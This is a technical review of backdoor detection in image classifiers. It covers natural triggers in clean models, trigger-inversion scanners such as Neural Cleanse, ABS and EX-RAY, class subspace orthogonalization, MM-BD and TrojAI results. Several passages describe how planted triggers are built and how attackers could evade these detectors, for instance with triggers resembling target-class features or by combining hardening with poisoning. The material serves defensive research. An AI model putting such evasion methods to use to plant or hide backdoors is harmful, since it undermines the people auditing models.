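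*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) describes a search for faint triggers in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. For each class, the search looks for the pattern that most favours that class over its strongest competitor, with an L∞ limit on how much any colour value may change. A class counts as suspicious if its pattern favours it unusually strongly. As in the search with squares of fixed width, the defender fixes the size of the change and compares its effect across classes. The search needs about 1,000 unlabelled images, which don't have to show the classes that the model recognises.

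A defender can also avoid assuming any kind of trigger. For each class, *MM-BD* (2022) searches for an artificial input that gives that class the largest possible lead over all the others, without starting from a clean image. It then checks whether any class's lead is unusually large. The idea is that training on a trigger makes the network overconfident in the target class, whatever the trigger looks like and however many source classes it has. This avoids the mismatch but no longer measures the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues point out that an unattacked class with very distinctive features can also have an unusually large lead, and that a backdoor planted with very few poisoned examples may not produce one.

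## Observations of clean models: small triggers that nobody planted

Every detector that looks for an unusually small trigger relies on unattacked classes being hard to reach, but a small perturbation is enough to reach some of these classes. A natural trigger is a small pattern that makes a clean model classify most images, or most images of one source class, as a particular class, although nobody trained the model to respond to it. Trigger inversion can find this pattern just as it finds a planted one, and the result may look like a recovered backdoor.

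### Why a clean class can be close to another

A clean model can have a small trigger because two of its classes look nearly alike. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) examined a clean model from the second round of TrojAI, where teams had to pick out the backdoored models from a mixed set. The models in that round classified artificial traffic signs on photographed backgrounds. Two of this model's classes were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A search for a trigger from one class to the other produced a small patch that resembled the other sign's symbol. *Neural Cleanse* and ABS, another scanner that uses trigger inversion, both reported the model as backdoored, even though the patch resembles the feature that a correct classifier should use to tell the two signs apart.

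The same problem occurs in models that classify real photographs. In a clean ImageNet model, Liu and colleagues found a 25 by 25 pixel patch that shows features of a junco (a small songbird), including its eyes and beak. With the patch in the top left corner, the model classified 78% of hummingbird images as juncos, although the hummingbird was still in the picture. They consider such triggers inevitable, since a large enough piece of another class's picture will change almost any model's answer. Backdoors become difficult to detect when a natural trigger is no larger than a planted one.

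The training data may also link a class to a small feature that doesn't define it. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives the example of cows that always appear on grass. A model trained on these pictures may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Liu and colleagues suggest that if a small pattern makes a model assign images of one class to a target class that looks nothing like it, the pattern's features are probably too common in the target class's training images.

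### A survey of 56 downloaded models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural triggers in 56 models that other people had trained normally and put online. Forty were image classifiers, 14 were text classifiers and two were for analysing compiled code. They drew 20 of the image classifiers at random from the 36 ImageNet models on the official website of PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit, and the other 20 from 32 CIFAR-10 models in two popular code repositories.

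They looked for natural triggers of the same kinds as those planted by 20 published backdoor attacks. For each image model, they tried to move all images into each of five or six randomly chosen target classes, and also tried three to five random pairs of a source and a target class. For most kinds of trigger, the search used 300 images for an ImageNet model and 100 for a CIFAR-10 model. They then measured the success rate on the whole test set or, for a pair, on all the test images from the source class. A natural trigger counted only if it was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind.

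The search found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. In VGG16, a standard ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the image sent 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. So a clean class can be easy to reach from nearly all the others, not just from one that looks similar. By comparison, the planted trigger in a backdoored ImageNet model shown by Tao and colleagues covers 4.6% of the image, about five times the area.

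This comparison probably makes the backdoored model look harder to fool than it is. The 4.6% is the size of the patch the attacker chose, and the *Neural Cleanse* experiments showed that a search can find a much smaller one. A fair comparison would use the smallest trigger for each model.

The kinds of trigger differed widely. These are the success rates of the best natural triggers that Tao and colleagues found in the 20 CIFAR-10 models, when they tried to move images of every class:

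| Kind of trigger | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.3% | 75.9% | 95.5% |
| Half of another image | 99.95% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 86.4% | 61.3% | 99.9% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% | 29.5% | 94.4% |
| Warping | 31.5% | 18.9% | 46.4% |

The result in the second row is unsurprising because the trigger replaces half the picture. Tao and colleagues concluded from the low rates for warping that natural warping triggers don't occur, because real images don't contain such twists. A defender who searches for warps would therefore find fewer natural triggers than one who searches for patches.

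Tao and colleagues also ran three existing scanners on the downloaded image models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural triggers, ABS found 53, and DualTanh found 65, all of them patches. Much of the difference between these counts and 315 must come from the other kinds of trigger, which these scanners weren't built to find.

Some of the natural triggers in the survey wouldn't cause a false alarm in *Neural Cleanse*, which compares the classes of one model with each other instead of applying a fixed size limit as the survey did. If all ten classes have equally small natural triggers, none stands out. This may partly explain why *Neural Cleanse* flagged none of the 50 clean CIFAR-10 networks that Xu and colleagues trained, even though Tao and colleagues found an effective natural patch in every CIFAR-10 model they tested. A scanner that flags any model with a trigger below a fixed size lacks this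 protection.

### How much the training data explains

Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the dataset. To test this, they took eight CIFAR-10 models with different architectures and built triggers that worked on three of them at once. Most of these triggers also redirected more than 70% of images to the target class in the other five models. The weakest trigger, which changes the style of the whole image, still redirected around half the images in three of the models. Random guessing would put 10% of images in the target class.

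Triggers built on two networks from the same architecture family usually worked better on other networks in that family than on networks from other families, although one patch trigger for a single pair of classes worked well across all the families. Training settings mattered less than architecture. Tao and colleagues retrained one network several times, changing one setting each time, and tested their existing triggers on each new version. Smaller training batches lowered the success rates by around 20%, but the triggers still redirected about half the images or more.

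These experiments show that models trained on the same data share weaknesses. Because Tao and colleagues never changed the dataset, the experiments don't fully separate the effect of the data from that of other things the models share, such as convolution. A stronger test would remove a suspect feature from the training images and check whether the natural trigger disappears.

An earlier study of clean ImageNet models gives similar evidence. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) calculated one perturbation per class directly from a network's weights, with an L∞ limit, to make the network misclassify images of that class. On VGG-16 the average success rate was 46%, but it was below 20% for 77 classes and above 80% for 37. Success rates for the same class differed by only 11 percentage points on average between VGG-16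 and ResNet-18, which has a different design. Much the same classes were weak in both networks, which suggests a cause in the data. But these perturbations show how easily images leave a class, whereas the norm gap depends on how easily images reach one.

### The trade-off over trigger size

If a scanner uses a fixed limit on trigger size, the limit has to be high enough to catch large planted triggers. In the second TrojAI round, 276 models had polygon-shaped triggers of 85 to 3,200 pixels. Liu and colleagues ran ABS with different limits on the 552 clean models from the same round. The number of false alarms rose steadily with the limit, and at 3,200 pixels ABS flagged more than 400 of the clean models. With a lower limit, the scanner avoids many of these false alarms but misses some of the larger planted triggers.

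The false alarm rate also depends on the number of clean example images. Liu and colleagues found the highest rate in the fourth round, where the organisers supplied only two to five per class instead of 10 to 20.

### The EX-RAY test

Liu and colleagues kept the high limits and added a second test to remove the false alarms. They reasoned that a natural trigger should consist of the features that already distinguish the source class from the target class, while a planted trigger should mostly consist of other features. EX-RAY checks this at a late convolutional layer. The layer's output is a set of grids called feature maps, each of which shows where one learned feature appears in the image.

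The test first looks for the smallest set of feature maps that separates the two classes. Let a_S be the layer's output for an image of the source class S and a_T its output for an image of the target class T. The feature mask M has one value from 0 to 1 for each feature map, where 1 means swapping that map between the two images and 0 means leaving it alone. The search makes the sum of M as small as possible while meeting two conditions:

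- (1 − M)·a_S + M·a_T makes the network answer T.
- (1 − M)·a_T + M·a_S makes the network answer S.

The test then works as follows:

1. Find the feature mask M₁ that separates clean source images from clean target images.
2. Stamp the reversed trigger on the source images, and find the feature mask M₂ that separates them from the same images without the trigger.
3. Call the trigger natural if the two masks overlap enough, that is, if Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂), where β is a threshold between 0 and 1.
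4. If they don't overlap enough, check whether each mask can do the other's job. If swapping the maps in M₁ also separates stamped from unstamped images, and swapping those in M₂ also separates the two classes, with more than 80% accuracy each way, the trigger still counts as natural.

If every trigger that the scanner found in a model is natural, the model passes as clean.

Suppose the layer has four feature maps and M₁ is (1, 0.5, 0, 0). A trigger with M₂ = (0.9, 0.6, 0, 0) has an overlap of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Both masks add up to 1.5, so the overlap is 93% and the trigger looks natural. If M₂ is (0, 0.1, 1, 0.4) instead, it still adds up to 1.5, but the overlap is only 0.1, or 7%, so the trigger looks planted.

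The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can either add features of the target class or hide features of the source class. When Liu and colleagues required only the change from source to target in one clean model, the two masks had just one entry in common, and the test would have misclassified a natural trigger as a planted one. With the two-way swap, the masks overlapped heavily.

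The table shows what happened when they applied EX-RAY to the patch triggers that ABS had found:

| Models | Backdoored models flagged, ABS alone | With EX-RAY | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | With EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2 | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
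| ImageNet | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, counting separate tests on backdoors that use photo filters as triggers. It also discarded up to 30% of the backdoors that ABS had correctly found. With *Neural Cleanse* as the scanner in round 2, EX-RAY reduced the number of clean models flagged from 332 to 73 out of 552, and the number of backdoored models flagged from 180 to 127 out of 252. A defender who considers a missed backdoor much worse than a false alarm might reject that tradeoff.

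The test makes it more practical to search for very large triggers. Liu and colleagues ran ABS on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models and five with a backdoor whose trigger combined features of cars and aeroplanes. When ABS could use up to 600 of an image's 1,024 pixels, it flagged all 25 models. With EX-RAY, it still flagged all five backdoored models but only four of the clean ones. The trigger ABS found for the dog class in one clean model was full of dog features, while the one it found for the bird class in a backdoored model contained wheels.

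### Where EX-RAY fails

Some pairs of classes are so alike that almost any small perturbation moves images from one to the other. In one clean model, even the symbols at the centre of two signs looked similar. The natural trigger didn't resemble any feature that distinguished the signs, so EX-RAY did not remove the false alarm.

The opposite mistake happens when a planted trigger resembles the target class. In one backdoored model, the source and target classes differed strongly in border colour, red or white, and the trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as a natural trigger. An attacker who knows about the test could choose such a trigger on purpose.

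Liu and colleagues tried a related attack, training a backdoored CIFAR-10 model so that images with the trigger produced nearly the same internal activations as real images of the target class. ABS with EX-RAY still detected the backdoor, but as they strengthened the attack, the share of 20 clean models it wrongly flagged rose from zero to 65%. The attack can't have changed the clean models, so they presumably had to loosen the test to keep detecting the backdoor. At that strength, the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 82%, compared with 89% for the weakest version of the attack, a loss a buyer might notice.

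### Clean models that most TrojAI teams misjudged

The TrojAI evaluators took each team's best entry and identified the clean models that at least half the teams had misclassified. In most of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. In round 2, where ABS alone had so many false alarms, they found only two among the 72 clean models in the test set. A trigger that causes a false alarm in one scanner evidently doesn't cause one in all of them, and the teams' best entries could use information besides trigger size.

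In several rounds, these misjudged models had undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even when they have been perturbed to fool it. This finding seems to conflict with the simplest account of natural triggers. According to Liu and colleagues, the organisers introduced adversarial training in round 3 to move the classes apart and suppress natural triggers, and ABS did have a lower false-alarm rate in that round than in round 2. The two observations can both be true if adversarial training enlarges natural triggers in general but makes the models harder for detectors to judge. Reese and colleagues caution that the link between misjudgment and stronger adversarial training didn't appear in every round and that they haven't established a cause.

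The evaluators also searched directly for natural triggers in the traffic-sign models of round 11. They optimised patches of several sizes on clean and backdoored models, placing them on the sign or in the background. On the backdoored models, a few small patches worked unusually well, and in many of these cases the search had rediscovered the planted backdoor. Among patches with a success rate above 80% whose source class had a planted trigger, 73% led to the same class as that trigger. Once the evaluators removed the patches that overlapped with a planted backdoor, the success rates on clean and backdoored models were similar.

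Ordinary patch weaknesses were therefore about as common in clean models as in backdoored ones, which also had the planted backdoor. Most teams could still tell the two groups apart, since at least half of them misjudged only one of the 108 clean models in that round. A clean model can therefore have effective patches without most detectors classifying it as backdoored.

### False alarm or real weakness?

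Liu and colleagues regard a natural trigger as a false alarm. They argue that nobody attacked the model, so its maker doesn't deserve the blame, and that a backdoor scanner, like a virus scanner, should raise few false alarms. The distinction also matters to users, because a model with a planted backdoor is malicious and nobody should use it as it stands, whereas a model with natural triggers may be usable with care. They suggest that publishers state which of a model's classes are easily confused.

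They also found that planted backdoors are easier to repair. They retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models on correctly labeled images that carried the reversed triggers. The average size of the smallest trigger rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored models, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. Before the repair, the two averages were so close that a defender would have had trouble telling the groups apart by size alone.

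Tao and colleagues instead call a natural trigger a vulnerability. They compare it to a security hole in ordinary software, which is dangerous whether a programmer left it by accident or on purpose. An attacker with a copy of a clean model and a few images can search for a natural trigger and use it without touching the training data. The attacker may not even need a copy, since the natural triggers in the survey often worked on other models trained on the same data. Some defences against planted backdoors are also less effective against natural triggers. STRIP, a method for rejecting images that carry a trigger, let through at least 20% of images with a natural patch trigger in 17 of 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues explain that natural triggers use features the model learned from normal images, so there is less to set them apart.

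The disagreement is more about what a scanner is for than about the facts. All six people who wrote *EX-RAY* also co-wrote the survey. Somebody checking whether a supplier tampered with a model should count a natural trigger as a false alarm, while somebody checking whether a sticker can fool the model should count it as a correct warning. A small norm is direct evidence only about whether the model can be fooled. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" to "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended to manipulate the model.

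### Moving the classes apart

Those who regard natural triggers as a real weakness can use class-distance hardening to make them larger. One such method, MOTH, measures the distance between two classes by the L1 norm of patch triggers. It uses *Neural Cleanse* to find a trigger in each direction between two classes, stamps the triggers on images and trains the network to classify those images correctly. It repeats this with the pairs of classes likely to improve the most.

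*DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to changes that cover the whole image, such as colour filters. Changing the colour tones made a clean ImageNet model assign 96% of the validation images of one kind of fish to a bird class. The altered images had tones similar to those of the bird images. DECK finds such changes with two networks, one that turns an image into features and one that turns features back into an image. A layer between them learns to alter the features so that the classifier mislabels the resulting image. DECK then trains the classifier to label the altered images correctly.

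On average, hardening increased the distances between classes by 59.65% and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Tao and colleagues measured these distances in a network's internal features, so they aren't comparable with mask norms. By this measure, MOTH didn't increase the average distance in ordinary CIFAR-10 and house-number classifiers, so making patches less effective evidently does little to make colour changes less effective.

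The survey of downloaded models found the same limitation. When Tao and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network against patches, the success rate of natural patches fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. But natural colour filters still worked on 36% of images, down from 48%, and replacing half the picture worked every time.

Hardening could also make planted backdoors easier to detect. If publishers hardened their clean models, an attacker could no longer rely on a natural trigger and would have to plant one. The resulting small distance would then stand out. *DECK* tested part of this idea on 14 clean models from TrojAI's fourth round that a leading scanner had wrongly flagged. After these models were hardened, the scanner flagged none of them, and it still detected as many backdoored models as before.

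However, they hardened only models they knew to be clean. A defender who receives an unknown model can't do that, and hardening every model would remove much of the evidence, since DECK greatly weakens planted backdoors too. The plan therefore depends on publishers hardening their models before release. An attacker could falsely claim to have done so, or could harden a model while planting the backdoor. When *DECK* tested simultaneous hardening and poisoning on one CIFAR-10 network, with a poisoning rate of 20%, the backdoor worked on only 60% of images and accuracy on clean images was 84%, compared with 92% for a clean network.

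Some natural triggers will remain whatever the publisher does. If two blue octagonal signs differ only in their central symbol, a patch that replaces one symbol with the other produces a genuine picture of the other sign, and the model would be wrong to keep its original answer.

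## Comparisons of norm size alone with norm size plus a second signal

A class can have a small norm because an attacker planted a trigger or because of the class's own features, and the norm alone doesn't distinguish the two. Several detectors therefore look for a second kind of evidence. Yang and colleagues tested most directly whether this helps, by running the same detectors on the same models with and without an addition called class subspace orthogonalization (CSO). Their study appeared in December 2025 and at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

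### Suppressing a class's own features

Detectors of this kind compute a score for each class, such as the norm of the smallest mask. In the target class, both the trigger and the class's own features, such as a truck's wheels, contribute to the score. In every other class, only the class's own features do. An unattacked class with very distinctive features can therefore look as suspicious as the target class. CSO discourages the search from using the features of the class it is testing. This should leave little in an unattacked class, while the trigger remains available in the target class. (EX-RAY makes a similar comparison, but only after the search has found a trigger.)

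Yang and colleagues derive the idea for a linear classifier that gives class k the score wₖ·y for an input y. A simple detector finds the highest score each class can reach with an input of length 1. The best input points in the same direction as the weights, so this score is just the length of wₖ. They assume that the weights of an unattacked class are a sum of that class's training examples yᵢ, each multiplied by some number γᵢ that isn't negative. The target class t has an extra term for a poisoned example b:

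wₖ = Σ γᵢyᵢ for every class k other than t

wₜ = Σ γᵢyᵢ + αb

If the input must also be at right angles to every clean training example of the class, so that y·yᵢ = 0, then every term of wₖ·y is zero for an unattacked class, and so is the highest score. For the target class, the terms from the clean examples are also zero, but αb·y remains. Its highest value is the length of the part of αb at right angles to the target's clean examples, which is above zero unless b is a linear combination of those examples.

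Suppose inputs have four features. Classes A, B and C each have one feature of their own, and the fourth feature is a trigger for C.

| Class | Weights | Highest score | Highest score without the class's own feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 0, 0, 0) | 12 | 0 |
| B | (0, 7, 0, 0) | 7 | 0 |
| C (target) | (0, 0, 8, 5) | 9.4 | 5 |

Before the change, A looks most suspicious although nobody attacked it. Afterwards, only C has a score above zero.

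Real classifiers don't fit these assumptions exactly. Yang and colleagues say that the assumption about the weights holds for a multi-class perceptron, a simple linear classifier. But when the usual perceptron algorithm makes a mistake, it also subtracts the example from the weights of the class it wrongly predicted. The weights then contain examples from other classes, so the score doesn't fall to zero. CIFAR-10 also has 5,000 training images per class but only 3,072 dimensions. That many varied images would normally leave no direction at right angles to all of them, even for the target class.

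### The penalty in a deep network

For deep networks, Yang and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty and apply it to the network's internal activations instead of the pixels. The defender needs a few clean images of each class, usually ten. The method has two steps:

1. For each class t, learn a list vₜ with a value from 0 to 1 for every activation in the last convolutional layer. Choose the values so that the network still recognises the class from the activations that vₜ keeps, but not from the ones it removes. The activations it keeps represent the class's own features.
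2. While searching for a trigger, compare the activations of each stamped image with the class's own features in the clean images, and penalise any similarity.

The penalty for a stamped image x′ is

Cₜ(x′) = average of max(0, cos(a(x′), vₜ·a(x))) over the clean images x of class t

where a(x) is the list of activations for image x and cos is the cosine similarity. The penalty is 0 if the stamped image's activations are at right angles to the class's own features or point away from them. In *Neural Cleanse*, the search now minimises the sum of the old loss, the old penalty on mask size and 0.01 times the new penalty. The detector then compares the mask norms as before.

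For an unattacked class, a small mask that depicts part of a typical class member is now penalized, so the search may return a larger one. It can still return the small mask if that mask is effective enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Results with as little poison as possible

Yang and colleagues trained ten clean models and ten backdoored ones for each setting, and ran each detector five times per model with different random starting points. They counted a run as a detection only if the detector also identified the right target class. Each percentage is therefore a share of 50 runs, but these aren't 50 independent tests because they come from only ten models.

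The poisoning rate for each trigger was the lowest at which it still worked on roughly 90% of images. For a 3 by 3 patch on CIFAR-10, this was 0.1%, or 50 of the 50,000 training images. Earlier studies often used far higher rates, which make backdoors easier to find. In its own paper, UNICORN, a newer trigger-inversion method, detected 95% of patch backdoors at a poisoning rate of 5%. In this test, at 0.1%, it detected 54%.

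The table shows results for *Neural Cleanse* and the pairwise method, which searches for a small pattern added to the image. Every backdoor had all classes except the target as sources.

| Image collection | Detector | Clean models passed | Patch backdoors found | Warping backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | *Neural Cleanse* | 72% | 90% | 26% |
| | with CSO | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| | Pairwise method | 62% | 0% | 46% |
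| | with CSO | 72% | 54% | 62% |
| GTSRB | *Neural Cleanse* | 62% | 72% | 72% |
| | with CSO | 74% | 82% | 78% |
| | Pairwise method | 42% | 44% | 80% |
| | with CSO | 66% | 42% | 92% |
| TinyImageNet (40 classes) | *Neural Cleanse* | 10% | 100% | 38% |
| | with CSO | 28% | 100% | 36% |
| | Pairwise method | 100% | 40% | 28% |
| | with CSO | 100% | 56% | 48% |

CSO usually helped. It made *Neural Cleanse* better at finding backdoors on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but reduced its false alarms only on GTSRB. It also raised the detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 74% for triggers that differ from image to image, but only from 0% to 18% for a trigger that reduces the number of colours in the picture. The detection rate for clean-label backdoors remained very low, at 4%.

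The study also included a stealthier attack, which cut the detection rate of *Neural Cleanse* for patches with a single source class from 94% to 48%. With CSO, the rate fell from 90% to 66%. For these patches, CSO therefore improved detection only against the stealthier attack, by 18 percentage points.

### When an alarm means little

On TinyImageNet, *Neural Cleanse* found the patch backdoor in every run, but it also flagged clean models in 90% of runs. Suppose a defender checks 1,000 such models, of which 100 have a patch backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* would flag all 100, along with about 810 of the 900 clean models. Only 11% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 10% if the defender picked models at random. CSO would raise about 648 false alarms, and 13% of its alarms would be correct.

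The pairwise method with CSO would find only 56 of the 100 backdoors, but it raised no false alarms on the clean models in any run. Even allowing for the small number of clean models, an alarm from this detector is much better evidence of a backdoor.

The perfect detection rate is informative, since guessing among 40 classes would give the right target only 2.5% of the time. The mask norms could be used to identify the target class in a backdoored model, but not to tell whether a model was backdoored, because the outlier test also found a suspicious class in most clean models. The number of classes doesn't explain these false positives, since GTSRB has 43 classes and *Neural Cleanse* flagged clean GTSRB models in only 38% of runs.

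The warping results on CIFAR-10 show the same problem at a lower detection rate. *Neural Cleanse* identified the backdoor in 26% of runs and flagged clean models in 28%. With CSO, these figures were 54% and 30%, so the second signal added information in this case.

### Is the trigger separate from the class's own features?

CSO depends on the trigger producing activations unlike those of the target class. Yang and colleagues checked this in CIFAR-10 networks by measuring how similar various images were to the target class's own features in a late layer:

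| Trigger | Source images without the trigger | Source images with the trigger | Other target-class images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Warping | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Different for each image | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Fewer colours | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

They conclude that triggers generally have little in common with the target class's own features, because images with the trigger were always less similar to the target class than its real images were to each other. This fits patches and warping, which didn't make images any more like the target class. But the other two triggers, which reduce colours or differ from image to image, more than doubled the similarity, so a penalty on the class's own features probably also suppresses part of those backdoors. That may be one reason CSO found so few of the colour-reducing triggers, but it can't be the whole explanation,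 since CSO found more of the triggers that differ from image to image than of the warping ones.

*CSO-LLM* extends the same approach to language models.

### Penalties on implausible triggers

An earlier way to improve on mask size was to reject triggers that an attacker would be unlikely to use. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, examined the triggers that a search like the one in *Neural Cleanse* found in one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier. The incorrect triggers were often very large, scattered across the picture or placed over the sign. They reasoned that an attacker would want to leave the sign visible, so they considered only simple shapes and common symbols in a corner of the image.

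Their search adds four penalties to the usual loss:

- **Size.** The penalty grows with the values in the mask and with any colour in the pattern outside it.
- **Scatter.** This is the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring mask values. A solid 4 by 4 square away from the image's edge has a sum of 16, while 16 isolated pixels have a sum of 64.
- **Blocking.** The search cuts the trigger's area out of the image and adds a penalty if the network no longer recognises the true class.
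- **Surplus pixels.** The search gives the network the trigger alone, without the rest of the image, and adds a penalty if the network doesn't put it in the target class. This favours pixels that contribute to the backdoor.

TABOR also replaces the mask norm in the outlier test with a score that combines these properties:

score = log(area) + log(scatter) − log(success rate) − log(accuracy without the trigger's area) − log(success rate of the trigger alone)

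A low score is suspicious. Because the score uses logarithms, halving the success rate raises it by as much as doubling the area. A small trigger that hides the sign can therefore get a higher score, and so look less suspicious, than a larger one that leaves the sign visible.

Guo and colleagues tested TABOR and *Neural Cleanse* on traffic signs and 50 ImageNet classes, using as triggers white or black squares and Firefox logos of five sizes, in different corners. *Neural Cleanse* often missed the backdoors, and it flagged a clean model. They report that TABOR correctly judged whether there was a backdoor in every setting, although it usually also flagged some unattacked classes. TABOR also recovered many triggers more accurately than *Neural Cleanse*. For an 8 by 8 square on traffic signs, the overlap between the planted and recovered triggers was 0.97 for TABOR and 0.58 for *Neural Cleanse*,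 where 1 is a perfect match.

But all these triggers were in corners, as TABOR assumes, and each image collection had only one clean model, which is too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

### The maximum margin

*MM-BD* reports a larger comparison. Its method looks for a class whose score can exceed the others by an unusually large margin, rather than for a small trigger. For each class, it starts the search from 30 random images and keeps the largest margin it finds.

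The margin should be unusually large for the target class because the trigger looks the same in every poisoned image, while ordinary features vary (pictures of birds, for example, show different species from different angles). The network overfits to the repeated trigger, which raises the target's score and lowers the other classes' scores.

A linear model gives a partial argument for this. Suppose that the model classifies every training image correctly with a margin of at least τ. For a clean image x of source class s, the score of s exceeds that of the target t by at least τ. After the attacker adds the trigger v and trains the model, the score of t must exceed that of s by at least τ:

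wₛ·x − wₜ·x ≥ τ

wₜ·(x + v) − wₛ·(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves

wₜ·v − wₛ·v ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to overcome the source class's lead and then create an equal lead for the target. The trigger alone therefore favours the target over the source by at least 2τ, while an ordinary training image is only guaranteed a margin of τ. Both figures are minimums, so an unattacked class could still have an even larger margin.

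*MM-BD* evaluates the largest margin with the same kind of p-value test as the pairwise method. The comparison used 30 clean models and 30 backdoored models per attack, except on TinyImageNet, where it used ten of each. It used thresholds chosen to give the other detectors their best results.

| | *Neural Cleanse* | TABOR | *MM-BD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 models passed | 57% | 70% | 87% |
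| Clean CIFAR-100 models passed | 53% | 43% | 100% |
| Clean GTSRB models passed | 67% | 57% | 90% |
| Clean TinyImageNet models passed | 30% | 40% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, random-coloured patch found | 97% | 73% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, one altered pixel found | 37% | 93% | 100% |

TABOR no longer had a clear advantage over *Neural Cleanse* in these tests. It had fewer false alarms on two of the image datasets and more on the other two. *MM-BD* attributes TABOR's weak results to its extra assumptions about a trigger's shape and colour.

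The margin test needs no clean images and took 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 308 for *Neural Cleanse*. But it can miss backdoors planted at low poisoning rates. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it found none of the colour-reducing backdoors at a poisoning rate of 1% and 66% of them at 10%. Adding CSO raised these figures to 36% and 88%. The share of clean models that passed also rose by 10 percentage points on each of the three image collections. The combination had the best overall results in the study.

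Combining the margin test with CSO also worked against an attack aimed at CSO's premise. Yang and colleagues made "dog" the target class and used pieces of a dog's face as the trigger. At the highest strength they tried, images with the trigger were almost as similar to the dog class's features as other dog pictures were. The combination still detected the backdoor in 90% of runs. They didn't report this experiment for the detectors that use norms.

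According to *MM-BD*, a clean class can also have an unusually large margin if its natural features hardly vary, or if the training set has far more examples of some classes than of others.

### Does a pattern found on one image work on others?

For two-class models, where the outlier test can't work, Xiang and colleagues test each class separately. For each clean image in a class, they search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction. They then apply it to the other images in the class and record the share whose predictions also change. They repeat the search from new random starting points, adding any further images whose predictions change, until four searches in a row find no more. The expected transferability is the average of these shares over all the images.

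If it is above 1/2, they conclude that the other class is a backdoor target. The threshold comes from considering two random images of the same class. Let M be the probability that each image's perturbation also works on the other, and N the probability that neither does. In the remaining cases, with probability 1 − M − N, it works in only one direction. A perturbation chosen from one of the two images at random therefore works on the other with probability

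M + (1 − M − N)/2 = 1/2 + (M − N)/2

The expected transferability is above 1/2 exactly when M is larger than N. In a clean model, the smallest perturbation usually depends on the individual image and rarely works on another, so N should be larger. In a backdoored model, the search can find the trigger from either image, so M should be larger. For example, the expected transferability is 0.2 if M is 0.1 and N is 0.7, and 0.85 if M is 0.8 and N is 0.1.

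The formula is exact, but the claim that N exceeds M in clean models is an observation about typical networks. A clean model with a strong natural trigger could be an exception.

Xiang and colleagues tested the threshold on two-class models built from six image collections, with 20 clean images per class. When they searched for added patterns, they correctly identified every target class in 136 of 145 backdoored models and flagged none of the 145 clean ones. When they searched for patches, they did so in 103 of 105 backdoored models but flagged 14 of the 145 clean ones. A defender who doesn't know the trigger type would run both searches and get all 14 false alarms.

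Within each image collection, the norms of these models' backdoored and clean classes were mostly distinct, so two-class models can have a norm gap. But the best norm threshold differed between collections, while the threshold of 1/2 for expected transferability worked for all six.

### Tests that fix the size

A defender can also set a size limit and measure how well a perturbation within that limit carries over to other images. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) does this without choosing a target class. For each clean image, it finds a perturbation that makes the network misclassify it, then adds that perturbation to every image in the set. The fool rate is the share of these image-perturbation pairs in which the network's answer changes. Fool concentration is the share that changes to the most common new class.

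On Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the fool rate was 0.08 in both clean networks and between 0.30 and 0.81 in the eight backdoored ones. Fool concentration was at most 0.03 in the clean networks and at least 0.15 in the backdoored ones.

Two of the four triggers were designed so that no linear classifier could separate triggered images from clean ones. One of them reflected three pixels around their average brightness, making dark pixels bright and bright pixels dark. No fixed pattern produces this change in every image, yet the fool rate was 0.79 in one network and 0.64 in the other. This suggests the networks had also learned to respond to a fixed pattern that the attacker never used.

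The right size limit still depends on the model. If it is too small, hardly any answers change, and if it is too large, nearly all of them do, even in a clean model. Huster and Ekwedike therefore measure both quantities at many sizes and combine the results with a classifier. Training the classifier requires a collection of models known to be clean or backdoored, which most defenders don't have.

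Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, search for a pattern for each class using only one clean image. They average the network's output over 40 copies of the image with random noise added, which makes the gradient follow strong features such as the trigger instead of meaningless detail. The pattern's L2 norm is capped at 5 or 10. Every class has the same cap, so the norm can't identify the target class. They identify it by adding each pattern to other clean images and choosing the class whose pattern works on them.

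They tried this on four backdoored models. The patterns for the true target classes worked on 88% to 99.5% of other images on average, while those for other classes hardly worked. Given the same single image and the target class, *Neural Cleanse* found triggers that worked on at most 16%. One planted trigger had an average L2 norm of 47.5, but a pattern within the norm limit of 10 still activated the backdoor.

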